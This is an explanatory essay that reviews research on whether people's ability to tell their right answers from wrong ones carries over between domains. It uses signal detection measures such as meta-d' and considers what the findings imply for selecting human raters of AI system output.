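# Whether metacognitive ability carries over between domains, and what that means for screening AI raters

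## Measuring how well people know when they are right

Metacognition is awareness and judgment of one's own mental processes, such as feeling that a forgotten name is on the tip of the tongue or suspecting a mistake halfway through a sum. Psychologists use the narrower term "metacognitive ability" for how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They measure it by giving people a task, asking after each answer how confident they are, and checking whether they are more confident when they are correct.

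Psychologists disagree about whether metacognitive ability is one ability or several. If a person's confidence is a good guide to her accuracy when she compares two patterns of dots, it may or may not be as good a guide when she recalls a list of words or checks an argument. Domain generality is the degree to which people with high metacognitive ability in one domain also have it in others.

The disagreement matters in practice to anyone who hires people to judge AI output. Employers can select these raters with a short test whose answers they already know. *IDEA* (2026), a paper on decision-making with language models, describes a test in which 11 candidates answered 20 items, and the 8 who got at least 85 percent right became annotators.

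Suppose a pharmacist passes this kind of test. The questions were about medicines and everyday facts, and she got nearly all of them right. On her first day of work, she sees two answers from an AI system to an engineer's question about why a steel weld cracked two days after it cooled. One attributes the crack to hydrogen trapped in the metal, and the other to the filler wire. Both are fluent, and she has no welding experience. She picks the hydrogen answer and rates her confidence at 80 percent.

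Her employer is paying her to judge this item because it has no answer key. Her verdict comes only with her stated confidence of 80 percent. If her confidence tracks her accuracy, the employer can accept the verdicts she gives at 80 percent and send those she gives at 55 percent to a metallurgist. Raters may also get a disproportionate share of hard cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the AI system's rating stands whenever its confidence passes a threshold, and people rate the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, warn that human biases can lead to systematic errors when people evaluate models more capable than themselves.

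One possible remedy is to also record confidence during the test and hire the people whose confidence matched their accuracy on it. Whether this would help with the weld depends partly on what "matched" means.

### Two raters with the same score

Here, the first-order task is the task itself, such as choosing the right answer. A confidence rating is how certain a person says they are, after answering, that their answer is correct. A qualification item is a test question with a known answer, and the target task is the work the employer is hiring for.

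Ruth and Nadia each answer 100 qualification items. Each gets 70 right, and each marks 70 of her answers "highly confident" and the other 30 "less confident".

| | Ruth | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Right, highly confident | 60 | 49 |
| Right, less confident | 10 | 21 |
| Wrong, highly confident | 10 | 21 |
| Wrong, less confident | 20 | 9 |

Ruth and Nadia have the same accuracy and the same average confidence, but Ruth's confidence is a better guide to whether she is right. When she is highly confident, she is right 60 times in 70, or 86 percent of the time. When she is less confident, she is right 10 times in 30, or 33 percent of the time. Nadia is right 70 percent of the time either way, so her confidence gives an employer no information about whether an answer is correct. If the employer sends every less-confident answer to a second person, that person will see 20 of Ruth's 30 mistakes but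 only 9 of Nadia's 30, the number expected from picking 30 of her answers at random.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish metacognitive bias, sensitivity and efficiency, which are easy to confuse. Metacognitive bias is a person's general tendency to report high or low confidence, regardless of accuracy. Ruth and Nadia have the same bias, since both use the high rating 70 times. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. Ruth has a good deal of sensitivity, while Nadia has none. Metacognitive efficiency is sensitivity relative to performance on the first-order task, and much of the research into domain generality relies on it.

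A person can have perfect sensitivity and still be heavily biased. Servajean and Servajean (2026), who apply these measures to language models in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who states 100 percent confidence in every correct answer and 99 percent in every wrong one. Her ratings separate right answers from wrong ones without error, but she is very overconfident. An employer who knows her habit can still use her ratings by reading 99 as "wrong". If a rater is always 20 points too confident, the employer can subtract 20. No such adjustment would make Nadia's ratings useful, because they contain no information about which of her answers are right.

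Fleming and Lau explain that a person's overall self-rating may differ from her actual score because she is reluctant to admit weakness or because she is unaware of it, and that a single number cannot separate the two. Telling them apart requires a confidence rating after every answer, so asking a candidate once how good she is at the work is not enough.

### From confidence ratings to meta-d'

The obvious statistic is the plain correlation between being confident and being right, which is 0.52 for Ruth and zero for Nadia. But bias also affects it. A modest person who gives nearly every answer the low rating will show a weak correlation, even if she can tell which of her answers were right.

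The type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is a better starting point. "Type 2" refers to the judgment about one's own answer, and "type 1" to the judgment that produced the answer. The type 2 hit rate is the share of right answers that got high confidence, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that did. Ruth's rates are 0.86 and 0.33, and Nadia's are both 0.70. The curve shows hit rates on the vertical axis and false-alarm rates on the horizontal one. A confidence scale with four levels has three places to draw the line between "high" and "low", which gives three points, and the curve runs through them from the bottom left corner to the top right.

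The area under this curve summarizes sensitivity. It equals the probability that a random right answer was given higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Nadia's area is 0.5, which is chance. Ruth's is 0.76 if we join her single point to the corners with straight lines. Being more willing to tick "high" in general moves a person along her curve but, at least in theory, doesn't change the area.

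Difficulty does not leave it alone. The same person will show a larger area on an easy test than on a hard one, and seeing why requires a little signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell two things apart on noisy evidence. Picture a rater who must say which of two answers, A or B, is the correct one. Each pair leaves her with some impression in favour of A or of B, and the theory treats the strength of that impression as a number. Over many items where A is correct the numbers form a bell curve. Over many items where B is correct they form another, and the two overlap. The distance between the peaks, in units of their common standard deviation, is d' (read "d prime"). Two proportions are enough to compute it:

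d' = z(share of A-items on which she says A) − z(share of B-items on which she says A)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If she says A on 77 percent of the A-items and on 23 percent of the B-items, her d' is about 1.5. A d' of zero means she is guessing.

Confidence fits into the same picture. The rater chooses A or B according to the side of the midpoint on which her impression falls, and she feels sure when it falls a long way from the midpoint. Call the distance at which she starts to say "highly confident" k. Now imagine an ideal observer, someone whose confidence draws on all the evidence that went into her choice, and suppose that she has no leaning towards A or B. For her, the formulas that Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, set out reduce to these:

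type 2 hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − k) / Φ(d'/2)

type 2 false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − k) / Φ(−d'/2)

Φ(x) is the share of the area under the standard bell curve that lies to the left of x, and the two denominators are the chances of being right and of being wrong. For this observer, d' determines the whole type 2 curve, and k only sets which point on it applies.

Maniscalco and Lau work through a case with d' = 2 and k = 1, in which the ideal observer is highly confident on 59 percent of her right answers and 14 percent of her wrong ones. If d' is halved to 1 and k stays the same, as if the same person had moved on to harder questions, the figures become 45 percent and 22 percent. Her insight into her own evidence is still perfect, but she has less evidence to go on. If d' were zero, she would be right only by chance and could not tell her right answers from her wrong ones.

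*A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) proposed a measure that in effect runs this calculation backwards. The measure, meta-d', is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings a person actually gave. Because meta-d' is in the same units as d', the two can be expressed as a ratio, meta-d'/d', which is the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency.

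Take a rater whose d' is 1.5, so that she gets 77 percent of two-option items right. An ideal observer with the same d', and with k at 0.75, would be highly confident on 65 percent of her right answers and 29 percent of her wrong ones. Our rater is also highly confident on 29 percent of her wrong answers, but she manages only 51 percent on the right ones. The ideal observer who would produce that pair of figures has a d' of 0.9, and would get only 67 percent of the items right. So the rater's meta-d' is 0.9 and her efficiency is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. On Fleming and Lau's reading of the ratio, she has lost 40 percent of the evidence behind her choices by the time she comes to rate her confidence. (In practice software fits meta-d' to every level of the confidence scale at once, and does not assume that people lack a leaning towards one response.)

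A simulation in Fleming's *HMeta-d* (2017) shows the measure working as intended. Fleming generated answers and confidence ratings from a model with d' = 2, then added random noise to the internal signal behind the ratings without changing the answers. The fitted d' stayed at 2.0, and the ratio fell to about 64 percent.

Ruth's results are odd on this measure. If her 100 items had two options each, she did worse than guessing on the 30 items where she was less confident, getting only 10 right, and would have done better to switch all 30 answers. Her d' would be about 1.05 and her meta-d' about 2.6, for a ratio of about 2.5, compared with zero for Nadia. Ratios above 1 are possible, and Fleming explains them by extra information, such as a hunch or further thought, that affects the confidence rating but not the choice. But a ratio as high as Ruth's should make an employer wonder why she never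 changed an answer, or whether the items really had two options.

Dividing by d' lets researchers compare people who differ in ability and tasks that differ in difficulty, such as a memory test that is easier than a visual one. A strong candidate and a weak one who make equally good use of what they know will have different ROC areas but the same ratio. Without some such correction, a researcher studying domain generality could mistake general competence for a general metacognitive ability, because people who are good at both first-order tasks would show high metacognitive sensitivity on both.

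The correction works fairly well. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared hard and easy conditions in three large data sets. On average, meta-d' rose by about 2.5 standard deviations from hard to easy, while the ratio fell by less than 0.2, which is a slight overcorrection.

### Correlating people across tasks

Researchers can use a score that is comparable across tasks to test whether metacognition is domain-general. The same people do tasks from different domains and rate their confidence after each answer. The researchers then estimate each person's metacognitive efficiency on every task and correlate the scores across people. The scores should be positively correlated if metacognition is a single ability, and uncorrelated if each domain has its own.

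In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) used a design of this kind with 181 young adults in Grenoble. The participants remembered word pairs, answered general-knowledge questions, judged which of two circles held more dots, and added digits while keeping letters in mind. Every task had 40 trials with two options each, so that differences in format would not be mistaken for differences between domains.

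A correlation of this sort reflects how people rank relative to one another, not how high their scores are. Mazancieux and colleagues found that efficiency was higher on average in the memory tasks than with the dots, but that difference is compatible with any correlation. For example, everyone could be less efficient with the dots and still rank in the same order.

Squaring the correlation between people's scores on two tasks gives the shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one set of scores that is associated with variation in the other. A correlation of 0.2 means 4 percent shared variance, 0.4 means 16 percent and 0.7 means 49 percent. The Grenoble study reported correlations from 0.28 to 0.69, and put the shared variance between 7 and 48 percent. *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (2025), a later confirmatory study, reports up to 15 to 20 percent, which corresponds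 to a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.45.

For hiring, the share of people hired who would also do well in the new domain is easier to interpret than shared variance. If an employer hires the half of candidates with the highest metacognitive efficiency on a test, and scores follow a bell curve in both domains, then with no correlation, half of those hired would also be in the top half in the new domain. That share rises to 56 percent with a correlation of 0.2, 63 percent with 0.4, and 75 percent with 0.7. So even with a correlation of 0.4, which may be real and of considerable theoretical interest, more than a third of the people hired would be in the bottom half in the new domain.

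### What screening takes for granted

To get from the pharmacist's test to her 80 percent on the weld, an employer needs more than domain generality.

The test score must reflect a stable ability. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from stable differences between people rather than noise. A short qualification test is poorly suited to producing a reliable score because it records few mistakes. Someone who passes a 20-item test with a pass mark of 85 percent has made at most three, which is very little evidence of whether her confidence drops when she is wrong. Adding items helps but does not guarantee a stable score, since Rahnev found that efficiency scores from different days agreed poorly even when scores from odd and even trials agreed well.

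The ability must also carry over to the new domain. Cross-task correlations measure this, but only for the tasks psychologists have chosen. They don't show how closely moving from dots to word pairs resembles moving from pharmacology to metallurgy.

The ability must also show in the rater's confidence on the target task. The employer needs sensitivity there, meta-d', rather than efficiency, which is meta-d' divided by d'. Meta-d' therefore equals efficiency times d'. Suppose the pharmacist has an efficiency of 0.6 that carries over to welding without any loss. Her d' was 3 on the test questions, and she got 93 percent of them right, but on welding questions it is 0.3, and she gets only 56 percent right. Her meta-d' for welding is 0.18. If she is highly confident on 30 percent of her wrong answers about welds, she will be highly confident on about 34 percent of her right ones. Even though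 her metacognitive ability has transferred completely, her 80 percent is almost no help in judging whether an answer is right. If she is sensible, she will lower her confidence on everything to do with welding. The employer could then send the whole subject to someone else, but this is a shift in bias and would not show which of her verdicts to keep.

Employers should ultimately care about predictive validity, the correlation between the screening score and later performance on the target task. Suppose the score correlates 0.7 with the stable ability, that ability correlates 0.4 with its counterpart in the new domain, and the counterpart correlates 0.7 with how well a rater's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones on the job. If the unexplained variation at each step is unrelated to that at the others, the predictive validity is the product of the three correlations, 0.7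 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.2.

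## The case for a general metacognitive ability

A person who rates her confidence in an answer is judging how likely it is to be right, whatever the task. People who believe in a general metacognitive ability think one process makes this judgment for every kind of decision, and that it works better in some people than in others. If so, anyone who ranks high among her peers at judging her answers about dots should also rank high at judging her memory. Lund, Correa and colleagues, in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, liken the process to a conductor in charge of a whole orchestra, whereas on the rival view each group of instruments has its own director.

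If metacognitive ability is general, someone with poor eyesight and an excellent memory could judge her answers equally well in visual and memory tasks, even if she performs much better on the memory tasks. *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* (2011) gave an early version of this argument. Participants looked for a striped patch that stood out by its contrast in one task and by its tilt in the other. Their performance varied considerably between the tasks, but their metacognitive ability stayed stable, which the researchers attributed to a general mechanism. Both tasks were visual, though, so the result is weak evidence about memory or knowledge.

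### How one process could judge every decision

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked out what such a process might compute. They start from a weakness in the signal detection model, which can't explain how people often notice their own errors almost as soon as they make them. In that model, a single impression determines both a person's answer and her confidence in it. An impression that favoured the other answer would have led her to choose it, so she could never think she had just made a mistake, and her confidence on a two-option question could never fall below 50 percent.

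In Fleming and Daw's "second-order" model, a person has two impressions of each item. One drives her choice, and she uses the other, together with the choice itself, to rate her confidence. The two impressions are related because they come from the same item, but each has its own noise. She would use the same computation to judge someone else's answer. When she looks over a colleague's shoulder, she has her own view of the question, sees which answer the colleague picked, and knows roughly how often the colleague is right.

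By Bayes' rule, if the person chose A, her confidence is proportional to a product of two terms:

P(A is correct | second impression) × P(she chooses A | second impression, A is correct)

To get a probability, she divides this product by the sum of the products for A and B. Suppose both impressions average +1 when A is correct and −1 when B is, with a standard deviation of 1, and that their noise correlates at 0.6. She gets 84 percent of such items right. If she has chosen A and her second impression is +1, her confidence should be 92 percent. If it is 0, which favours neither answer, her confidence should still be 69 percent, because she is usually right and so her choice of A is evidence for A. If it is −1, her confidence should be 34 percent, so she has probably made a mistake.

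The middle case leads to the odd prediction that making a choice should improve a person's judgment of it. Fleming and Daw found support in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, who asked people whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. Participants' confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong answers better when they gave them after deciding rather than before. Fleming and other colleagues had also applied magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, while people made visual judgments. Pulses that conflicted with a participant's own response lowered confidence in correct answers without changing accuracy.

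In this model, a person can have low metacognitive sensitivity either because her second impression is noisy or because it is so similar to the first that it contains the same errors and can't help her detect them. Metacognitive bias comes instead from false beliefs about how reliable her impressions are.

The argument for generality is based on the information the brain must combine to judge its own responses. Fleming and Daw imagine a task in which people respond to sounds with their eyes and to pictures with their hands. To judge both kinds of response, the brain has to combine evidence from either sense with a record of either kind of movement. They conclude that this convergence should be "flexible and domain-general", and suggest the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, as one place where it might happen.

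That is a good reason to expect a shared process, but a shared process doesn't guarantee that people rank the same across domains. Everyone might carry out the computation equally well and differ only in the noise of the second impression, which could come from the visual system in one task and from memory in another. People's metacognitive ability in the two tasks would then be uncorrelated despite the shared process. *Are the Contributions of Processing Experience and Prior Beliefs to Confidence Ratings* makes the related point that correlations between domains may understate how general the process behind confidence is. That may reassure a psychologist looking for a general process, but an employer choosing raters needs the ranks to carry over. Fleming and Daw also simulated only two-option perceptual decisions, and they don't claim that people always judge their confidence this way.

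### Four tasks in Grenoble

Most earlier studies had found no significant correlation in metacognitive sensitivity between domains. Mazancieux and colleagues suspected that these studies, with samples of 23 to 52 people, were too small. A study of 30 people will miss a true correlation of 0.3 about two times in three, even with perfect measurement. The team calculated that its 181 participants in Grenoble were enough to give a stable estimate of a correlation of 0.4.

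The participants studied 40 word pairs for 2.5 seconds each, then saw one word from each pair and chose its partner from two options. The general-knowledge questions covered cinema, sport, art, history and geography. The circles of dots appeared for 0.7 seconds. In the fourth task, participants saw a string such as 7A5N2 for one second, then chose between the correct summary, 14AN (the sum of the digits followed by the letters), and a near miss such as 16AN. After every answer, they rated their confidence from 0 (a guess) to 100 percent in steps of ten.

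The average d' on the letters-and-digits task was 2.58, so a typical person makes only about four mistakes in forty trials. A short qualification test also yields few mistakes.

Mazancieux and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical model, which estimates individual and group values together and allows for the uncertainty in each person's score. It treats a person's four efficiencies, on a logarithmic scale, as a single draw from a four-dimensional bell curve and estimates the correlations between them directly. People whose ratings are compatible with many different efficiencies have little influence on the result. For each pair of tasks, the model gives a best estimate and a 95 percent interval, the narrowest range that contains 95 percent of the probability.

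| Pair of tasks | Efficiency (95% interval) | Average confidence | First-order performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and general knowledge | 0.69 (0.36 to 0.94) | 0.39 | −0.08 |
| Dots and letters-and-digits | 0.65 (0.35 to 0.89) | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Word pairs and letters-and-digits | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.63) | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.41 (0.14 to 0.66) | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| General knowledge and letters-and-digits | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.65) | 0.37 | 0.25 |
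| Word pairs and dots | 0.28 (−0.03 to 0.60) | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Five of the six intervals for efficiency exclude zero. The top row is the best evidence for a general ability. People who were good at the dots task were no better than others at general knowledge, yet efficiency on these two tasks had the highest correlation of any pair. A general talent for tests would have made performance correlate too.

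The intervals are wide, however. For dots and general knowledge, the shared variance could be anything from 13 to 88 percent. The interval for word pairs and dots just includes zero, but most of it lies well above zero, so that result doesn't settle whether the two are related.

The correlations in the table also call for some caution, because they come from an analysis chosen after the data were collected. Mazancieux and colleagues had preregistered a different measure, the area under the type 2 ROC curve. They had good reason to switch to the hierarchical model, because the area depends on performance, which varied a lot between tasks and people. But when they estimated each person's efficiency separately, only two of the correlations remained significant. The model also estimates the correlation between people's underlying efficiencies, with the noise of a 40-trial test removed, whereas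 an employer hires on the noisy scores.

Average confidence also carried over. Five of the six correlations were significant, and the sixth, between word pairs and dots, narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. These correlations can't be compared with the higher ones for efficiency, because the confidence figures are plain correlations between averages, and a person's average confidence depends partly on how well she did. Someone who found the word pairs easy and the dots hard had good reason to be more confident about the word pairs, however confident she tends to be in general.

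Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that the general ability may be skill at judging how hard a question is. This could explain why metacognitive ability with dots is related to metacognitive ability with general knowledge but not with word pairs. Difficulty is visible in the dot task, because the two circles hold either similar or very different numbers of dots. People also largely agree on which general knowledge is obscure, since most of them know that a famous actor is easier to name than a minor one. Arbitrary word pairs offer few such clues, so the skill is less useful there.

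The researchers acknowledge that this is a guess made after seeing the results. If it is right, the employer in the welding example has a problem, because the pharmacist may be excellent at sensing which questions about medicines are hard but would need to know something about welding to do the same for questions about welds.

### Vision and memory in other samples

Other researchers have compared metacognitive ability in vision and memory, the pair on which the Grenoble results were least clear. McCurdy, Maniscalco and colleagues (2013) found a correlation of 0.47 in 34 people, but warned that outliers had probably inflated it. They also thought the brain might contain distinct metacognitive systems despite the correlation in behaviour. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* (2018) reports a repeat with 96 people and two-option tasks in both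 domains. The correlation was 0.31, or 0.25 with outliers included, both close to the 0.28 from Grenoble.

McWilliams, Bibby and colleagues (2023) reported a much higher figure in *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition*. They had 304 adults aged 18 to 83 play an online game with two tasks. In the memory task, participants saw a set of pictures for two seconds and then chose which of two pictures had been in it. In the visual task, they looked at a mixture of red and blue shapes for three seconds and said which colour was more common. Each person did at least 100 trials of each task and rated their confidence on a slider from "complete guess" to "absolutely certain".

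The game became harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after each mistake, which kept everyone near 71 percent correct. This removed most of the differences in first-order performance. The Grenoble team could only correct for those differences statistically.

McWilliams and colleagues estimated the correlation in efficiency at 0.60, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.79. When they split the sample into six age groups of about 50 people each, the estimates ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, and five of the six intervals excluded zero. The correlation showed no sign of changing with age, but several intervals ran from just above zero to nearly 1, so the study could have missed a fairly large change.

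Average confidence correlated at 0.81 between the two tasks, roughly twice the highest figure from Grenoble. The correlation is probably this high partly because difficulty was fixed. When everyone gets about 71 percent right on both tasks, a person's average confidence depends mostly on a general tendency to report high or low confidence, which seems to be very stable. Older participants were less confident than younger ones on both tasks, though they did just as well and had similar efficiency.

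Chance may partly explain why 0.60 is so much higher than 0.28 or 0.31, since the intervals from the game and from Grenoble overlap a good deal. The setting may also have contributed, because both tasks belonged to the same game, with the same slider and the same summary of accuracy and confidence after every 20 trials.

Careless participants could also raise the correlation. Someone who moves the slider more or less at random will have low efficiency on both tasks, and a few dozen such people in an online sample would produce a positive correlation even if no general metacognitive ability existed. McWilliams and colleagues excluded one participant for giving the same rating on every trial of a task, but that check won't catch people who vary their ratings without thinking. An employer may not mind, since a test that weeds out careless raters is useful even if it doesn't measure metacognitive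 ability. High correlations also aren't typical. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* (2026), which covers ten tasks, reports only weak generality.

Fleming wrote the hierarchical software and co-authored the Grenoble study, the lifespan study and the study by Lund and colleagues. The three studies are therefore not independent confirmations, though that is no reason to doubt their results.

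### Nutrition and economics

Lund and colleagues preregistered a confirmatory test of the general ability under stricter conditions, covering visual perception, memory for recently learned material and general knowledge. They wrote two knowledge quizzes, one about nutrition and the other about global economics. Each quiz adjusted its difficulty to how the person was doing, and the two were matched in performance and surface features.

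The team also controlled for cognitive ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that intelligence researchers attribute to a common factor called *g*. Clever people might simply be better at using confidence scales, in which case an apparent general metacognitive ability would just be intelligence. The correlations in both bias and efficiency remained after the adjustment, and the shared variance of up to 15 to 20 percent is calculated from these adjusted correlations. Lund and colleagues take this as broad support for a metacognitive "g-factor".

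Nutrition and economics had the weakest correlation of any pair, weaker than the correlations between knowledge and perception or memory. Almost anyone would have predicted the opposite, because the two quizzes drew on the same kind of memory, looked alike and were equally hard. This result is awkward for the idea that a general process judges all our decisions, since such a process should handle both quizzes easily.

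This result supports the general view in one respect, because the most similar pair of tasks did not have the highest correlation. It should have if the correlations between tasks came only from their shared format, such as the same buttons and the same rating scale.

It is much less welcome for someone hiring raters. The Grenoble quiz mixed all its subjects and gave each person one score, so it couldn't show whether someone who judges her answers well in history also does so in sport. The two quizzes by Lund and colleagues are the closest in this group of studies to the pharmacist's move from medicines to welds, and the general ability accounted for the least in that pair.

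Lund and colleagues suggest that "metacognitive priors", the beliefs people bring to a subject about their own ability, may be responsible. Someone who reads food labels and skips the business pages may start the nutrition quiz expecting to do well and the economics quiz expecting to do badly. Hardly anyone has such expectations about a task with dots.

This explanation has a gap. A belief that raises or lowers all of a person's ratings on a quiz changes her bias, and bias isn't supposed to affect efficiency. Priors could still weaken the correlation in efficiency if they varied between questions on the same quiz. For example, someone may believe she knows Europe's economies but not Asia's. She will rate her European answers higher, which will raise her efficiency if the belief is true and lower it if it is false. Her beliefs about food may be better or worse informed than her beliefs about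 economies, so her efficiency could easily differ between the quizzes. Priors could also weaken the correlation if meta-d'/d' doesn't remove bias completely.

Hoogervorst, Banellis and Allen (2025), in *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs*, offer some indirect support. They tested 330 people on similar domains and found that confidence was strongly general but that people revised their beliefs about their own ability separately for each domain. If people learn how good they are one subject at a time, their priors could well be accurate in some subjects and wrong in others. Fleming and Daw acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of learning.

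### Does training transfer?

Any stable trait that affects two tasks, such as diligence, can produce a correlation between them. If an experiment improved people's metacognition in one domain and their metacognition in another domain then improved too, that would be better evidence of a shared process, because each person serves as their own comparison.

*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment of this kind. Participants did two tasks with images of words or abstract shapes. In the visual task they chose the image with brighter lines, and in the memory task they chose the image they had seen before. After a first session with both tasks, participants trained on the visual task alone, with either words or shapes, for eight sessions of 270 trials. A final session repeated the first.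 The analysis included 61 of the 102 people who began.

All of them earned points during training, but for different things. The 32 people in the control group earned points for the level of difficulty they reached. The 29 in the experimental group earned points for how closely their confidence matched their accuracy, according to this rule:

score = 1 − (accuracy − stated probability of being correct)²

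Accuracy was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The four confidence ratings, from "very low" to "very high", stood for probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. On nearly all the tasks, the program adjusted the difficulty to keep people at about 75 percent correct.

The experimental group's scores on this rule improved relative to the control group's on the kind of image used in training, on the other kind, and on the memory task, which nobody had practised. Carpenter and colleagues traced the gains to changes in both efficiency and average confidence, and found that earlier shifts in confidence helped explain later rises in efficiency. They concluded that training might improve metacognition in general.

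Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, looked at the same data session by session and found that the timing did not fit a training effect, because efficiency rose between the first session and the start of training, then stayed flat through all eight training sessions. Average confidence also jumped between the last five trials of the first session and the first five of the next.

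Rouy and colleagues saw two possible causes. One was that participants earned no points in the first session, and other research had shown that the prospect of a reward alone raises confidence. The other was that the meaning of the scale had changed. In the first session, a person who was purely guessing would choose "very low confidence". Under the later scoring rule, that rating meant she was certain she was wrong, and it earned an average of 0.5 for a guess, against 0.72 for either of the two middle ratings. Anyone who understood the rule would have stopped using the bottom of the scale straight away.

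So Rouy and colleagues repeated the experiment with rewards in every session and a scale of 50 to 100 percent throughout. Efficiency did not rise between the first session and the last. The Bayes factor was 0.17, meaning that the results were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. Even with the corrected scale, participants were as confident during training as the original experimental group had been. This suggests that the rewards were the likelier cause of the jump, though Rouy and colleagues were cautious about comparing confidence across studies.

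If they are right, participants in the original experiment carried over a new way of using the rating scale from the visual task to the memory task, which would fit the strong correlations in average confidence. This would be useful to an employer who wants all raters to mean the same thing by 80 percent, but it would not teach Nadia to tell her right answers from her wrong ones.

The replication is too small to rule out a training effect. It had only 18 participants because Rouy and colleagues had preregistered a rule to stop as soon as the Bayes factor passed a set threshold, which happened at the first check. They used the original study's control group for comparison instead of recruiting their own. They also note that their participants began with somewhat higher efficiency than the original experimental group, perhaps because of the rewards, and may have had little room to improve.

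## The case for separate abilities in each domain

The pharmacist in the welding example knows that hydroxyzine and hydralazine are easy to mix up, so she distrusts her first answer when a question involves either drug. She doesn't know which mistakes are easy to make about welds, so she has no similar reason to distrust her first answer there.

People who believe in separate abilities think that in most metacognition, a person has to infer whether her answer is right from clues, and the clues vary with the task. When she glimpses two clouds of dots, she might go by how clearly she saw them. When she recognizes a word from a list, she might go by how quickly it felt familiar, which will mislead her if she happened to read the word in a newspaper that morning. So someone can be good at reading visual clues without knowing when to distrust a feeling of familiarity. *Are the Contributions of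 Processing Experience and Prior Beliefs to Confidence Ratings* links this argument to Koriat's cue-utilization theory, according to which confidence is only as accurate as the information behind it.

If the theory is right, metacognitive ability should carry over between tasks that offer the same clues, even across domains. An experiment by Samaha and Postle fits this. Efficiency correlated between a visual task and a short-term memory task when both were about the tilt of a pattern, but not between two visual tasks, one about tilt and the other about contrast. However, small studies in this field often contradict each other, and this result conflicts with the 2011 study of striped patches. That study also compared tilt with contrast, and *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* gives the correlation as 0.71.

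### Students and their tests

Educational psychologists studied this question early because students who can't tell what they have learned don't know what to study next. Schraw and colleagues (1995), in *Does a General Monitoring Skill Exist*, gave college students tests in eight domains. Students who were confident in one domain tended to be confident in the others, and their bias, meaning over- or underconfidence, also tended to carry over. But students who were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones in one domain were no more likely than other students to be good at it in the others. Their test scores didn't correlate across domains either.

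In a second experiment, Schraw and colleagues matched the tests on every salient feature except content. This time, metacognitive sensitivity correlated across most or all of the domains. They concluded that the findings gave "qualified support" to a general monitoring skill, which people use alongside their knowledge of the subject.

Neither experiment is decisive. In the first, differences between the tests may have hidden a real correlation. In the second, performance also correlated, which could by itself explain the correlation in sensitivity. Meta-d', which could have corrected for this, did not yet exist.

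Later work on students and other adults is just as divided. In *A Further Test of the General Monitoring Skill Hypothesis*, Schraw and Nietfeld (1998) gave college students eight tests, some of "fluid" ability (solving unfamiliar problems) and some of "crystallized" ability (using acquired knowledge). Monitoring scores correlated across domains but fell into two groups, which suggested one general skill for each kind of test. *A two-process model of metacognitive monitoring* compared five models of people's judgments on three tests, and a domain-general model fitted best.

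*Does domain matter?*, however, reports a pattern similar to that of Schraw's first experiment, using tasks closer to ordinary work: general knowledge, financial calculations, probability calculations and recognizing emotions. People who were less overconfident on one task tended to be less overconfident on the others, but their sensitivity did not correlate across tasks. Because only bias carried over, these results offer little help to an employer who wants to know which of a rater's verdicts to trust.

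Metacognition may also become more general with age. *Explaining Individual Differences in Metacognitive Monitoring* describes research in which children aged 8 to 9 who monitored their arithmetic well also tended to monitor their spelling well, with a correlation of 0.42. Younger children showed no such link. Perhaps children begin with separate skills and later learn something that applies to both subjects, although monitoring may just be harder to measure in younger children.

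### Four memory tasks, a week apart

Kelemen, Frost and Weaver (2000), in *Individual differences in metacognition*, tested only learning and memory, where a general ability ought to be easiest to find. Participants judged how easy material would be to learn, how likely they were to remember what they had just studied, whether they would recognize an answer they couldn't recall, and how well they had understood a text. They took another version of the tests a week later.

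Kelemen and colleagues found that people's memory and confidence were consistent across two sessions a week apart, but the accuracy of their judgments was not. Someone who judged well on one task did not reliably judge well on another, or even on the same task a week later. The researchers took this as evidence against a general metacognitive ability. Weaver and Kelemen (2002) reason in *Comparing Processing-based, Stimulus-based, and Subject-based* that a general ability should produce consistent accuracy on a given task even when the tests are a week apart.

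Like a general ability, a separate ability for each domain should be stable over time. If people had an ability that applied only to judging whether they had understood a text, those who had it this week should still have it next week. Kelemen's results therefore count as much against four separate abilities as against one general ability. Either people have no stable metacognitive ability of any kind, or the tests were too noisy to detect one.

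Kelemen and colleagues raised the second possibility, speculating that stable performance might appear "using very large numbers of trials". *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* cites a visual experiment with hundreds of trials in which scores from its two halves correlated at 0.69. This answers only part of the objection, because both halves came from the same experiment, and Rahnev found much poorer agreement between scores from different days.

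The four tasks also differ from a rater's work. In three of them, participants make a prediction about learning or memory, whereas a rater gives her confidence after answering. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* reports a correlation of 0.40 between metacognitive ability in general knowledge and in recognition memory, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.60.

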